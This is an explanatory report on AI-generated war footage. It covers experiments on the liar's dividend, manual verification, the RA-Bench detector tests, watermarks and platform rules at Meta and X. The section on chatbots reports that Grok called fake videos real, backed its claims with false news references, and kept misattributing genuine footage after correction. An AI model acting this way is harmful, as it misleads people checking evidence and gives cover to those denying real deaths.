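Wittenberg and colleagues found that labeling an image only as AI-generated reduced belief in misleading posts but hardly affected people's willingness to engage with them. Labels warning that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing.

#### Warnings and mock-ups

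These experiments measure whether people still believe a claim after learning that the evidence for it is fake, which is the right test for fabricated evidence. Someone who learns that AI made the Bahrain tower video should stop treating it as evidence of damage, and labels probably help. They may work better here than they did for the confessions, because other people can film the tower, whereas the participants had no independent way to check whether the official took a bribe.

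The makers of a mock-up want it to influence people who know it is invented. A label on the Paris film would make clear that Paris had not been bombed, which the ending already implied, but viewers could still conclude that it might be. A novel about nuclear war can reasonably make its readers more worried about it. The influence becomes a problem when a vivid scene makes an event seem more likely than the evidence warrants, and an "AI-generated" label doesn't show how likely the event is. A label would also have to address the actual risk, for example by stating whether Iran has a reliable missile that could reach Paris.

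### Does fake footage make people doubt real footage?

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person can gain by calling genuine evidence fake. Schiff and colleagues describe two ways to gain it. The accused can make people unsure what to believe by pointing out that anything might be fake now, or can rally supporters by blaming the story on political opponents.

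Five experiments between 2021 and 2022 tested how more than 15,000 American adults reacted when politicians falsely dismissed real scandals as misinformation or deepfakes. Participants learned about scandals involving four politicians, each of whom had made an offensive remark. Some then read the politician's false claim, and others read no response.

False denials helped the politician when participants had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false denial. In a later experiment, false denials reduced the share who believed the politician had made the remark from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. The denials increased support among members of the politician's own party, independents and even members of the other party.

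When participants had watched a video of the remark, calling it a deepfake produced a significant gain in only one of four tests, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. That gain was 0.14 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small. The result is reassuring for anyone who relies on video evidence, but it is dated, because in 2022 hardly anyone could generate a convincing video and viewers had good reason to think that a recording was real. Between the first and fourth experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which may partly explain why the lie worked in the fourth.

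The one significant result in four tests came from the case that most resembles war, where a government that calls footage fake will nearly always blame the enemy for making it. A single result is thin evidence, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with video of an attack.

The table of confessions also shows what happened when Clark and Lewandowsky falsely warned participants that a real video was a deepfake. The share who relied on it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent, a drop of about a quarter. Even the general warning about deepfakes made people less sure of the official's guilt when the video was real, and the researchers recommend against using such warnings.

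#### Doubt without a liar

People can also reject real footage without any politician's encouragement. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues rejected 60.3 per cent of generated clips and 22.8 per cent of real ones. At those rates, someone who saw 1,000 war clips, 100 of them synthetic, would correctly reject about 60 fakes and wrongly reject about 205 real clips. More than three-quarters of the clips they dismissed as AI would be genuine. If half of the clips were synthetic, that share would fall to about 27 per cent, so suspicion does more harm when fakes are a minority.

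In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) distinguishes this kind of doubt from the liar's dividend. The study concerns Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. Mohamed sorted the most-liked replies to two posts on X about audio recordings.

In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted an AI-generated recording in which the army's leader seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1 per cent were distrustful and 9.4 per cent trusting. Only about a tenth of the reasons people gave for their distrust concerned AI. Far more concerned Gould's motives, and some people accepted the recording as real and defended what the army's leader seemed to say. People were right to distrust the post, but largely because of their politics, which would not help them spot a fake that suited their views.

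The other post came from a politician, Mubarak Ardol, who claimed in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Investigators found that it was authentic, and 91.4 per cent of 105 replies rejected his claim. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over one another with local jargon and private jokes. Ardol got no liar's dividend, partly because the technology in 2023 had limits that people could no longer count on in 2026.

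Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, was dead and that all later footage of him was AI-generated or showed a double. The fact-checkers at Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him from after his supposed death. Only 52.6 per cent believed it was real, and the rest rejected it or were unsure. Nobody surveyed people who had not heard the rumour, so it is unclear how much of this doubt the rumour caused. Mohamed argues that many people were ready to disbelieve the evidence that Hemedti was alive because they wanted him dead.

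Mohamed's evidence is limited because the replies come from people who chose to comment and whose comments others liked, and a hostile reply to a post is an imperfect sign of what the commenter thinks of the recording.

#### Real attacks that people called fake

Factnameh expected to find many old, mislabelled pictures when Israel bombed Tehran on 13 June 2025. That day it found mostly authentic footage, which some people were calling false. They claimed that a photograph of a body in the rubble came from Syria, but it was taken in Tehran. Later, a video emerged of an Israeli strike throwing cars into the air on a busy street. Many people online dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda for the government. Factnameh calls the video authentic but doesn't name the street. It may show the same attack as the disputed clip from Borhan Street, and other experts were less certain that clip was real.

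After the Minab school bombing in 2026, some opponents of Iran's government rejected a genuine photograph of the children's funeral. Fake videos may account for only part of this disbelief, because Iranians had long had reason to distrust footage that helped their government.

Governments have also suggested that real footage is fake. In September 2025 Donald Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated, even though Trump had announced the strike himself. Within a year Trump had posted AI videos of an attack on Kharg from the same account, so a similar claim about one of his real videos would now be easier to believe.

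The liar's dividend can also help defendants in court. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial before the International Criminal Court who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order. He can claim that somebody cloned his voice. The claim may help him even if the judges eventually reject it, because the possibility of a fake gives him a way to challenge the evidence.

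Synthetic scenes of war are often spectacular, and LeeYouk raises the concern that people who get used to them may come to expect real suffering to look like that. Genuine film of a damaged building, shot from a distance, could then seem minor. This is an argument rather than a finding, but researchers could easily test it by showing people the same genuine clip after either synthetic or ordinary footage.

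Fact-checking offers some protection. In an experiment by Schiff and colleagues, summarized in *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a fact-check eliminated politicians' gains from falsely denying scandals. But the experiment used written reports of peacetime scandals. In a war, a fact-checker may need days to find out where a video was filmed, and many people who saw the denial will never see the correction.

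### Why views don't measure persuasion

View counts are often the only figures available for a fake war video, and they can reach the hundreds of millions. They measure how often a platform played the video, but not whether viewers believed it or what they would have thought without it.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues compared the reach and likely consequences of their 112 British cases, which people had seen tens of millions of times. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 24 of those, the evidence suggested that too few people had believed the claim for it to cause such harm. They judged that the other 46 had substantial potential for harm. They warn that a claim's popularity is a poor guide to its effects.

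View counts are a poor measure of a video's influence, partly because viewers and platforms both select what gets watched. Someone who already hopes that Iran is winning will see more clips of burning Israeli cities and will need no persuading. Other viewers watch a video to laugh at it or debunk it. A sender can also buy views, as Israel seems to have done on YouTube. The size of the audience may not matter to the sender. If Trump wanted to frighten Iran's leaders with the Kharg videos, his intended audience was a few dozen people.

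### How to test a "your city next" video

To measure the effect of an official film of an imagined attack, researchers would need to decide at random who sees it and make several versions that differ in only one respect at a time. *Narrative Frames and Host Support for Refugees*, a trial registered for 2026 with about 1,500 Lithuanian adults, is one model. It uses three 90-second videos with the same storyboard and different voice-overs, plus a control group, and measures attitudes to Ukrainian refugees, including whether people will donate money.

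A test of the Paris film could work in the same way, with French viewers in six groups.

| What the group sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| A film of equal length on an unrelated subject | What people think without any appeal |
| The closing appeal as text only | Whether the pictures add anything |
| Paris under attack, with a label in every frame | The effect of a clearly marked mock-up |
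| The same film with only a closing title | Whether a constant label weakens the appeal |
| The labelled film set in an unfamiliar city | Whether it matters that the city is their own |
| Real footage from Ukraine with the same appeal | Whether an invented attack does more than a true one |

Afterwards, all participants would be asked how afraid they are and how likely they think a Russian attack on France is. They would also be asked whether they would support a no-fly zone over Ukraine, given that NATO pilots might have to shoot down Russian aircraft, and whether they would support retaliation if Russia struck a NATO country. The policy questions need to state the risks, because it is easy to support a measure that sounds risk-free. Last, participants should judge whether a genuine clip from another war is real, to show whether the film has made them more suspicious of real footage.

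The groups must be large because the effects are probably small. Researchers express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d, they need roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

The successful denials in the study by Schiff and colleagues had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size requires 400 people per group, or 2,400 for this design. Detecting one half as large would require four times as many. Spearing and colleagues had about 250 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

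Researchers should also repeat the questions some weeks later, because a fright that lasts only ten minutes matters little. For ethical reasons, they should tell anyone who watched the version without a constant label immediately afterwards that the attack was invented, but this could change those viewers' later answers. The experiments on confessions also suggest that the explanation might not fully undo the film's influence. The safest plan is to follow up only the groups that saw a label from the start.

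Such a test would be cheap for a defence ministry. Spearing and colleagues paid each participant £1.20 for about eight minutes. At that rate, payments for one round with 2,400 people would total less than £3,000, and a government could run the test before posting the film.

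## Can fake war footage be detected in time?

There are three ways to check a suspicious war video. Fact-checkers compare it with other evidence about the place and the event. A detector is software that estimates whether AI made a clip by looking for statistical traces of generation. Provenance tools look for a record or hidden signal that the maker's software added. Each method misses some fakes, so professional fact-checkers usually combine them.

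### Checking a video by hand

A fact-checker may take these steps, though not always in this order.

1. Find the earliest copy. The checker takes still frames from the video and searches the web for matching images. An older copy may predate the event, carry the maker's AI label or have a sharper picture.
2. Find the place. Buildings, street lamps, signs and road markings should match satellite images and street photographs.
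3. Work out the time. Shadows point away from the sun, and their length shows how high it is. If a 10-metre lamp post casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and tables of the sun's position show when that happens at that place. Weather records and the leaves on the trees help to narrow down the date.
4. Look for independent evidence. A large explosion in a city usually produces videos from several angles, news agency pictures and, later, satellite images.
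5. Look for impossible details, such as objects that vanish or change shape.

On 9 August 2026 an X account called "Iran Mil Updates" posted a 29-second video that supposedly showed Iran bombing Ben Gurion airport. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, identified the video as AI-generated in *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport*. The lamp posts in the video were grey, but those at the airport are red and white. A truck and a small building appeared and disappeared within a few seconds. A worker's vest bore the word "FLORA", which matched none of the three companies licensed to handle aircraft on the ground there.

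The vest is a weak clue, and Annie Lab accepted that workers might wear other uniforms. The date is much stronger evidence because the fact-checkers found a copy on Facebook from 8 March, so the video could not show an attack in August.

An early copy can also show details that later ones have lost. In December 2025 Full Fact checked a compilation of four clips that supposedly showed Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases that June. Many copies were too blurry to judge, but one posted on Instagram on 1 December was much sharper. Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, pointed to a warped door frame, a clock with meaningless symbols and a man who didn't react to an explosion. Lyu and Hany Farid concluded that three of the clips were probably AI-generated.

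They thought the remaining clip, in which a uniformed man runs across a room, was probably real. Its picture goes dark after the blast, as it might if the explosion had cut off the camera, while the fake clips continue. Labeling the whole compilation real or fake would have been wrong about at least one clip.

Some clues go out of date. According to PolitiFact, Farid noted in June 2025 that many fakes lasted eight seconds or less, or were made of eight-second pieces, because Google's Veo 3 could generate at most eight seconds at a time. Leading generators now produce 15 to 30 seconds at a time.

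Searching for the original doesn't always work either. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 16 frames from each of a set of altered videos and looked them up with Google Lens, an image search tool. They found the source footage only 26 per cent of the time, despite checking up to 160 results per video.

Checking by hand can also show that footage is real. After the bombing of the school in Minab in February 2026, journalists from several European broadcasters worked together to locate the building. According to the EBU, satellite images showed that it stood near two Revolutionary Guard buildings, which the journalists identified from signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos confirmed the area.

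### How detectors work

Engineers usually build a detector by training a neural network on large sets of real and generated clips to tell the two apart. The network may learn to use noise that is too even, textures that flicker between frames, or movement too smooth for a hand-held camera. It gives each new clip a score, and the user sets a cut-off above which to call a clip fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more real clips.

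A detection network learns the traces left by the generators in its training set, and a new generator may leave different ones. Many traces are also faint, and platforms can erase them when they compress video, because compression discards fine detail.

A detector's score of 99 per cent is easy to misread. It is the software's own estimate for one clip, and researchers have to test the detector on clips whose origin they already know to find out how often such estimates are right.

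### RA-Bench

Liang and colleagues ran such a test, RA-Bench, and published it in August 2026. It used their 1,830 real clips of crises and other public events and the fakes that nine generators had made from them. The researchers removed the sound and saved every clip in the same format so that a detector couldn't tell real from fake by file type.

The RA-Bench tests began with seven detectors from earlier research. One measure of a detector is how often it gives a fake clip a higher "fake" score than a real one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. In earlier published tests, the seven had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent. On RA-Bench, their average ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 per cent, depending on which generator made the fakes.

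The researchers also set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of real clips. On average the detectors then caught between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would have caught 5 per cent.

General-purpose AI models did a little better. The researchers asked ten of them whether each clip was real. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 63.4 per cent. This score averages its accuracy on real clips and its accuracy on fake ones, so guessing would again score 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called almost everything real and caught fewer than 5 per cent of the fakes. The smallest of China's Qwen3.5 models caught 19.7 per cent of the fakes under one set of instructions and 97.8 per cent under another, apparently because the second set led it to call nearly everything fake. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which the study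 did not cover.

Two more models had been trained specially on AI video. One of them, Skyra, scored about 69 per cent, but it was much better at catching fakes that lasted exactly five seconds. When the researchers set one generator's clips to about that length, the share that one version of Skyra caught rose from 33.8 to 96.4 per cent. Clip length had been a clue to the right answer in its training data, so Skyra had learned a shortcut much like Farid's eight-second one. When the researchers replaced the time stamps in its input with frame numbers, its score fell to about 55 per cent. The other model, BusterX++, never caught more than 9.1 per cent of any generator's fakes.

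The specially trained models had more trouble detecting fakes made from real images, the method that best suits a forger. On average, they caught 70.5 per cent of one generator's clips when it worked from a written description alone, 42.7 per cent when it started from a real photograph, and 28.3 per cent when it had real pictures for both the first and last frames. Gemini also struggled with the fakes that fooled people, catching about a third of the 633 clips that all five human reviewers had called real.

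#### What reposting does

Most people see a war video after several accounts have copied it. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues degraded 150 real clips and the fakes based on them in the same way. The table gives the average share of fakes that the specially trained models caught.

| What the researchers did to the clips | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% |
| Compressed them again | 29.9% |
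| Compressed them and added a news-style badge | 14.0% |
| Compressed them and halved the width and height | 7.9% |
| All of the above, and cut them to eight frames per second | 1.4% |

By the last row, the models classified almost every clip as real. The seven older detectors hardly changed because they had performed close to chance from the start. Eight frames per second is jerkier than most online video, so the final figure may understate how well the models would do in practice. But compression and shrinking are routine, and after those two steps alone the models caught about one fake in 13.

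The badge made the models more likely to accept a clip as real, although it changes nothing in the scene. That helps forgers, who sometimes present their clips as news, as the network behind the Evin posts did with its fake BBC Persian bulletin.

RA-Bench doesn't include the commercial services that many fact-checkers use, such as Hive Moderation. These services may be better than the research detectors.

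#### When only part of a video is fake

The Russian flag videos from Ukraine combined real footage of a settlement with an invented soldier. In June 2026 Yu and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell the real parts of such videos from the fake ones by searching the web for the original footage and comparing it with the altered version. They altered 222 videos, mostly of everyday subjects, and listed three to five false points in each for the models to find.

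GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4 per cent of the points. It found between 82 and 99 per cent where editors had spliced several real videos together, but 16.7 per cent where the researchers had inserted an AI-generated scene and 13.9 per cent where AI had changed an object. The models noticed that an inserted scene was extra material, but they explained it as footage from another real video. A user who relied on such an answer about a war clip might conclude that an AI-generated explosion was real but had happened somewhere else.

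The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to spot by looking, so the scores don't represent ordinary fakes. Three people with editing experience, who could also search the web, found 57.5 per cent of the points in a sample of 54 videos.

### False alarms in a day of war

A detector also does harm when it flags genuine footage. Yu and colleagues tested three of the models on 60 authentic videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7 per cent of them, and two of Anthropic's Claude models flagged 5 per cent.

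Suppose people post 10,000 different clips of a war in one day, and AI made 500 of them. The real share is unknown. Brookings, a US think tank, found that in early 2026 about one in 12 Community Notes on X referred to AI, but those notes concern disputed posts, and a note can be wrong. With 9,500 real clips, the number of false alarms is:

real clips × false-alarm rate = 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

The table shows what follows for three detectors. The first two are hypothetical, and the third matches the average of the seven older detectors on RA-Bench.

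| Detector | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of fakes, 5% false alarms | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| Catches 90% of fakes, 0.5% false alarms | 450 | 48 | 10% |
| Catches 5.4% of fakes, 5% false alarms | 27 | 475 | 95% |

A detector with Gemini's false-alarm rate would flag nearly 1,600 real clips. Some would show people being killed, and anyone who wanted to deny those deaths could cite the software. Brookings reports that this has begun. During the 2026 war, researchers documented investigators using supposed AI detection to reject authentic images.

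A detector can still help a fact-checker decide which clips to examine first, because a person then reviews each flag. A platform that put a public label on every flagged clip would need a false-alarm rate far below 5 per cent.

### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Provenance tools rely on software adding information when it makes or edits a file. The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials, or C2PA. A camera, editing program or generator records where the file came from and how it has changed, and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does. It then signs the record and hash together with a digital signature. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash, which won't match the recorded one if somebody has altered the picture without updating the record.

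A record of a clip's origin protects viewers only if the tool that made the clip attaches it, every platform along the way keeps it, and the last one shows it to them. Any of these steps can fail. The record is stored in the file alongside the video, so a screen recording doesn't copy it, and a platform may remove it when a user uploads the clip. Most genuine war footage has no record either, so a missing record doesn't prove that a clip is fake. A valid signature shows who signed the file but doesn't prove that the scene happened. For example, a camera would correctly sign footage it recorded of a fake playing on a screen.

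An invisible watermark is in the picture itself. Google's version, SynthID, uses neural networks, but a simpler scheme shows the principle. In a frame with a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, the generator follows a secret pattern to make half the pixels one step brighter and the other half one step darker, which nobody can see. To check a frame, software adds up the brightness of the first group and subtracts that of the second. If brightness typically varies by about 50 steps, the result for an unmarked frame is usually within about 50,000 of zero. In a marked frame the result is a million higher, or 20 times that usual variation.

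Because the watermark is spread over so many pixels, it can survive damage to some of them, and an unmarked picture is very unlikely to match it by accident. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a detector's score because the software checks for a signal that somebody added on purpose.

A negative result from Google's SynthID detector is little evidence that a clip is real, because the tool looks for Google's watermark and will usually miss clips from companies that use a different mark or none. People who run open-weights models on their own machines can also skip the watermarking step. When the tool does find a watermark, it reports that the file was "made or edited" with Google AI, so genuine footage sharpened with a Google tool could get the same result as a fabricated air raid.

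Visible labels are even easier to lose. In October 2026 a viral post presented a video of a wave swamping a ship as real, although Lead Stories found that copies labelled as AI had been online since at least March.

### A tower in Riyadh

On 18 November 2026 a Houthi attack damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower in Riyadh. The next day an X user posted a video of a damaged skyscraper, saying in Portuguese that Reuters had reported an attack on the tower. He also asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the attack was confirmed or AI-generated. Lead Stories published its verdict on 20 November.

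1. Malashenko, the fact-checker, confirmed the event. Reuters, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had all reported the attack, so only the footage was in question.
2. She ran a reverse image search, which turned up no well-known news organization distributing the clip.
3. Hive Moderation put the chance that the clip contained AI-generated material at 99.4 per cent.
4. SynthID found Google's invisible watermark.
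5. She concluded that the video did not show the real damage.

News organizations often miss genuine clips filmed by passers-by, so a lack of news coverage is only a reason for suspicion. Hive's score is high, but one score doesn't show how often the detector is wrong. The watermark proves that somebody used a Google tool, and together with the other two results it makes an invented scene much more likely than a retouched recording. The check didn't identify who made the video, and it cites no comparison with pictures of the real damage, which would have resolved the remaining doubt.

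Malashenko's recorded checks took about 45 minutes. The archived pages she links to show that she saved the post at 20:29 GMT and the search results at 21:12.

A fake from Ukraine was more awkward because its caption was largely right. On 17 November an X account called Sueta posted a video of the Kerch Strait bridge, which links occupied Crimea to Russia, with part of its roadway in the water. Ukraine had attacked the bridge that day and the day before, and its security service said it had destroyed an arch and the road beneath it. Hive rated the video 98.6 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and SynthID again found Google's watermark. Lead Stories rejected the footage the same day while confirming the attack. A day earlier, it had exposed another fake video of the bridge with the same logo.

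### Asking a chatbot

The man who posted the Riyadh video turned to Grok, as many people on X now do. Mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Five days later Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check" any post.

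Grok failed to reliably detect fake footage during the Twelve-Day War. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport passed 6.8 million views, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok's answers switched between denying and confirming the damage, sometimes within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

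BBC Verify found that in March 2026 Grok told many users the fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv was real. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) describes a similar clip in which missiles fell like rain and made no sound on impact. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes and supplied a date when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. It backed some of its assurances with false references to mainstream news outlets, according to CybersecAsia's *AI disinformation campaigns surge in US/Israel-Iran war* (2026).

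Grok also rejected real footage. BOOM found that within 24 hours it had attributed a genuine video of the Minab school to attacks in Pakistan and Afghanistan, before telling some users that it was recent footage from Iran. Grok also said that a genuine video of fire running along drainage canals in Tehran came from a 2017 wildfire in California, and kept saying so after X's head of product told it to take account of a Community Note. False denials like these from the platform's own chatbot give people a reason to dismiss real footage.

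Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. That would explain why the language made a difference. He advises asking narrow questions, such as what text is visible or which details are unclear, instead of "Is this real?"

The best measurement is Maldita.es' *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study of 46 viral claims from the 2026 football World Cup by the Spanish fact-checking organization and the University of Jaén. The chatbot Grok was right in 69 of 72 answers about written claims (95.8 per cent), but in only 121 of 245 answers about images and video (49.4 per cent). Most of its errors were failures to notice that the picture was altered or generated. Grok can look up a written claim, but there may be nothing to look up for a new video. The results may not apply exactly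 to war footage, which also involves false reports and propaganda.

Chatbots also depend on the human fact-checkers they seem to replace. Between the start of the war and 8 April, Grok's replies increasingly mentioned the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh, reaching 560 mentions in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). It is less clear whether published fact-checks improve chatbots' answers. Maldita.es saw no appreciable improvement in Grok's. Full Fact, which tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok from February 2026, found 39 major errors in five months. Some disappeared after it published its articles, but others didn't, and one Gemini model kept calling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

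Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that its own website now consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI said that the test differed from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Both objections are fair, and the current products may well do better. But Grok's mistakes in the war came from the version that people were using on X.

### How long a verdict takes

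Verification can be fast. Lead Stories rejected the Kerch video on the day it appeared and the Riyadh video a day after it was posted, helped by a watermark in both cases. Verification takes longer without one. Annie Lab published its check of the airport video on 24 August, 15 days after the post on X. By then, the post had more than 2,200 likes and 600 reposts, and people had repeated the claim in Russian and Arabic.

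Those delays are short for an investigation, but a clip can reach millions of people on social media within hours. No one seems to have published hour-by-hour view counts for these clips, so we can't tell what share of viewers saw them before the verdict. Newsrooms also have limited staff. AFP, which employs fact-checkers in many countries, reported in March 2026 that fakes about the war were multiplying faster than professionals could debunk them. The 45 minutes spent on the Riyadh video doesn't include the time before a fact-checker noticed it, and other clips went unexamined because nobody had time.

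Volunteer fact-checking hasn't solved the problem. Brookings found that X users wrote more than 5,000 Community Notes mentioning AI in the first weeks of the war. X shows a note only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so most notes never appear. The share that appear has fallen as the number of notes about AI has grown.

Exposing a fake once doesn't stop it from spreading again. Full Fact had debunked the compilation of Iranian base attacks in December 2025, but on 1 March 2026 an X user posted it as footage of the new war, and Weyand had to debunk it again for PolitiFact. To catch repeats like this faster, a platform could keep a list of exposed fakes and compare each new upload with it in seconds, which is much easier than judging a new clip.

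## What rules apply to platforms and to governments?

Meta already does something like this with fact-checkers' verdicts. When a fact-checker rates a video false, Meta's software can apply the rating to identical and nearly identical copies, which Meta then shows to fewer people. In June 2025 the system missed a fake video of the Israeli port city of Haifa. The case led to an unusually detailed ruling on synthetic war footage, but it concerns a privately run Facebook page. Few rules apply to governments that publish such footage, and those that do are hard to enforce.

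### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a 23-second video of ruined buildings and smoke, with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene. The page's owners presented the page as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines, and the caption mixed war headlines with mentions of wildfires and unrelated hashtags. AFP's fact-checkers found that what seems to be the same video on TikTok was AI-generated.

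The post had more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, six people sent Meta a total of nine reports about it, but Meta's software gave none of them enough priority for a person to review the post. Another program sent it to Meta's outside fact-checkers the day it was posted. They never got to it, because Meta flags more material than they can check.

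One of the six then appealed to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts. The user, who gave no sign of knowing that the video was fake, complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on Facebook.

The Board took the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company left the video up because it removes misinformation only if it is likely to "directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm" or to interfere with political processes. Meta told the Board that none of its outside partners had warned it about the video, and it did not provide its own analysis of the harm the video might do.

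Meta also had three labels it could have used, which the Board described in its full decision.

- "AI Info" goes on automatically when software finds a generator's marker in a still image. On video and audio it appears only if the user discloses the use of AI.
- "High Risk" is for realistic altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's own policy staff can add it.
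- "High Risk AI" is the same label for media with reliable signs of AI.

Meta applied none of these labels to the Haifa video. The page that posted it was posing as a news outlet and had no reason to disclose that the footage was fake. Meta's policy staff did not look at the post until the Board chose the case, and they then decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, but this did not change its automated moderation.

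The Board overruled Meta on 10 March 2026, ten days into the next war with Iran, finding that Meta should have added the "High Risk AI" label to the video. It agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video. The footage exaggerated the damage from an Iranian attack and probably distressed the people it deceived, but the Board thought it unlikely to provoke violence by Israeli civilians or to influence their government's response. The Board also criticized Meta for relying on partners to tell it about harm.

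The video had already been removed by the time of the ruling. After the Board asked who ran the page, Meta found that the administrators had broken rules on false identity and on artificially boosting engagement. It disabled three accounts, which took down the page and everything on it. The page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta scheme for creators. Rules on false identity and artificial engagement can be effective against fake news outlets, but they don't help against a foreign ministry that posts a fake under its own name.

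The Board also made seven recommendations. The table gives Meta's responses of 8 May 2026, as reported by Board co-chair Mansour in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for partners | Already does this, according to Meta |
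| Show Content Credentials to users wherever they exist | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detectors for video, audio and images | Partly implemented |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools make | Partly implemented |
| Use the two "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI | Assessing whether it is feasible |

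Mansour was unimpressed, partly because Meta had kept some earlier recommendations under assessment for more than two years. He also doubted Meta's claim that it already looks for dangerous falsehoods on its own. Meta's experts list harmful claims ahead of critical events, which helps with an election but much less with a war that starts suddenly.

In September 2026 the Oversight Board decided a similar case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, about a deepfake of a Scottish councillor. Two people, including the councillor, had reported the video, and again no human at Meta had reviewed it. The Board ordered its removal as hate speech and again found Meta's labelling rules inadequate.

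Meta has since become stricter about disclosure. According to a Meta help page, its rules had asked users to label realistic AI video and audio but not still images. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending the work of users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). This gives honest creators a reason to label their clips, but it will catch dishonest ones only when Instagram's software recognizes a clip as AI, and detectors do badly on video that has been compressed and reposted.

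### X's payment rule

On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a penalty for creators who earn money from their posts. Creators who post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it lose those payments for 90 days, and a second offence ends the payments permanently. X finds offenders through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals that AI generators leave in a file.

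X's rule on AI-generated war videos was its first requirement to disclose AI content of any kind, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It does not apply to accounts outside the payment scheme or to AI content on other subjects, and posts that break it stay up. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) pointed out that people had shared the same three clips from the game Arma 3 at the start of every new conflict for a decade. The rule doesn't cover that game footage, or still images such as the Tehran Times' fake satellite picture.

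The two ways of finding offenders, Community Notes and file metadata, are also weak. X never shows most of the notes that people write, and reposting a file can strip its metadata.

Even so, if X is right that nearly all the accounts spreading these videos were seeking its payments, a rule about payments could reach most of them. X has not published how many accounts it has suspended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule has worked.

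In November X showed advertisers a broader system. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes software that labels posts as AI-generated and explains why, so that creators can dispute the label. If X adopts the system, it could apply to a ministry's posts as well as other users' posts.

### How platforms treat official accounts

Platforms have usually given officials more freedom than other users. Meta has long excluded politicians' posts from its fact-checking programme. Under a policy adopted in 2019, Twitter could leave up an official's post that broke its rules, behind a notice, if the public had an interest in seeing it. Both companies reasoned that people should be able to see what their leaders say.

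In practice, officials who post synthetic footage have faced little more than a note on the post. None of the published accounts of the Paris, Tehran Times, Evin and Kharg posts describes a platform removing any of them. A Pakistani government post that used Arma 3 footage was still on X in March 2026, according to 404 Media. Some of Press TV's fakes were taken down, apparently by Press TV itself.

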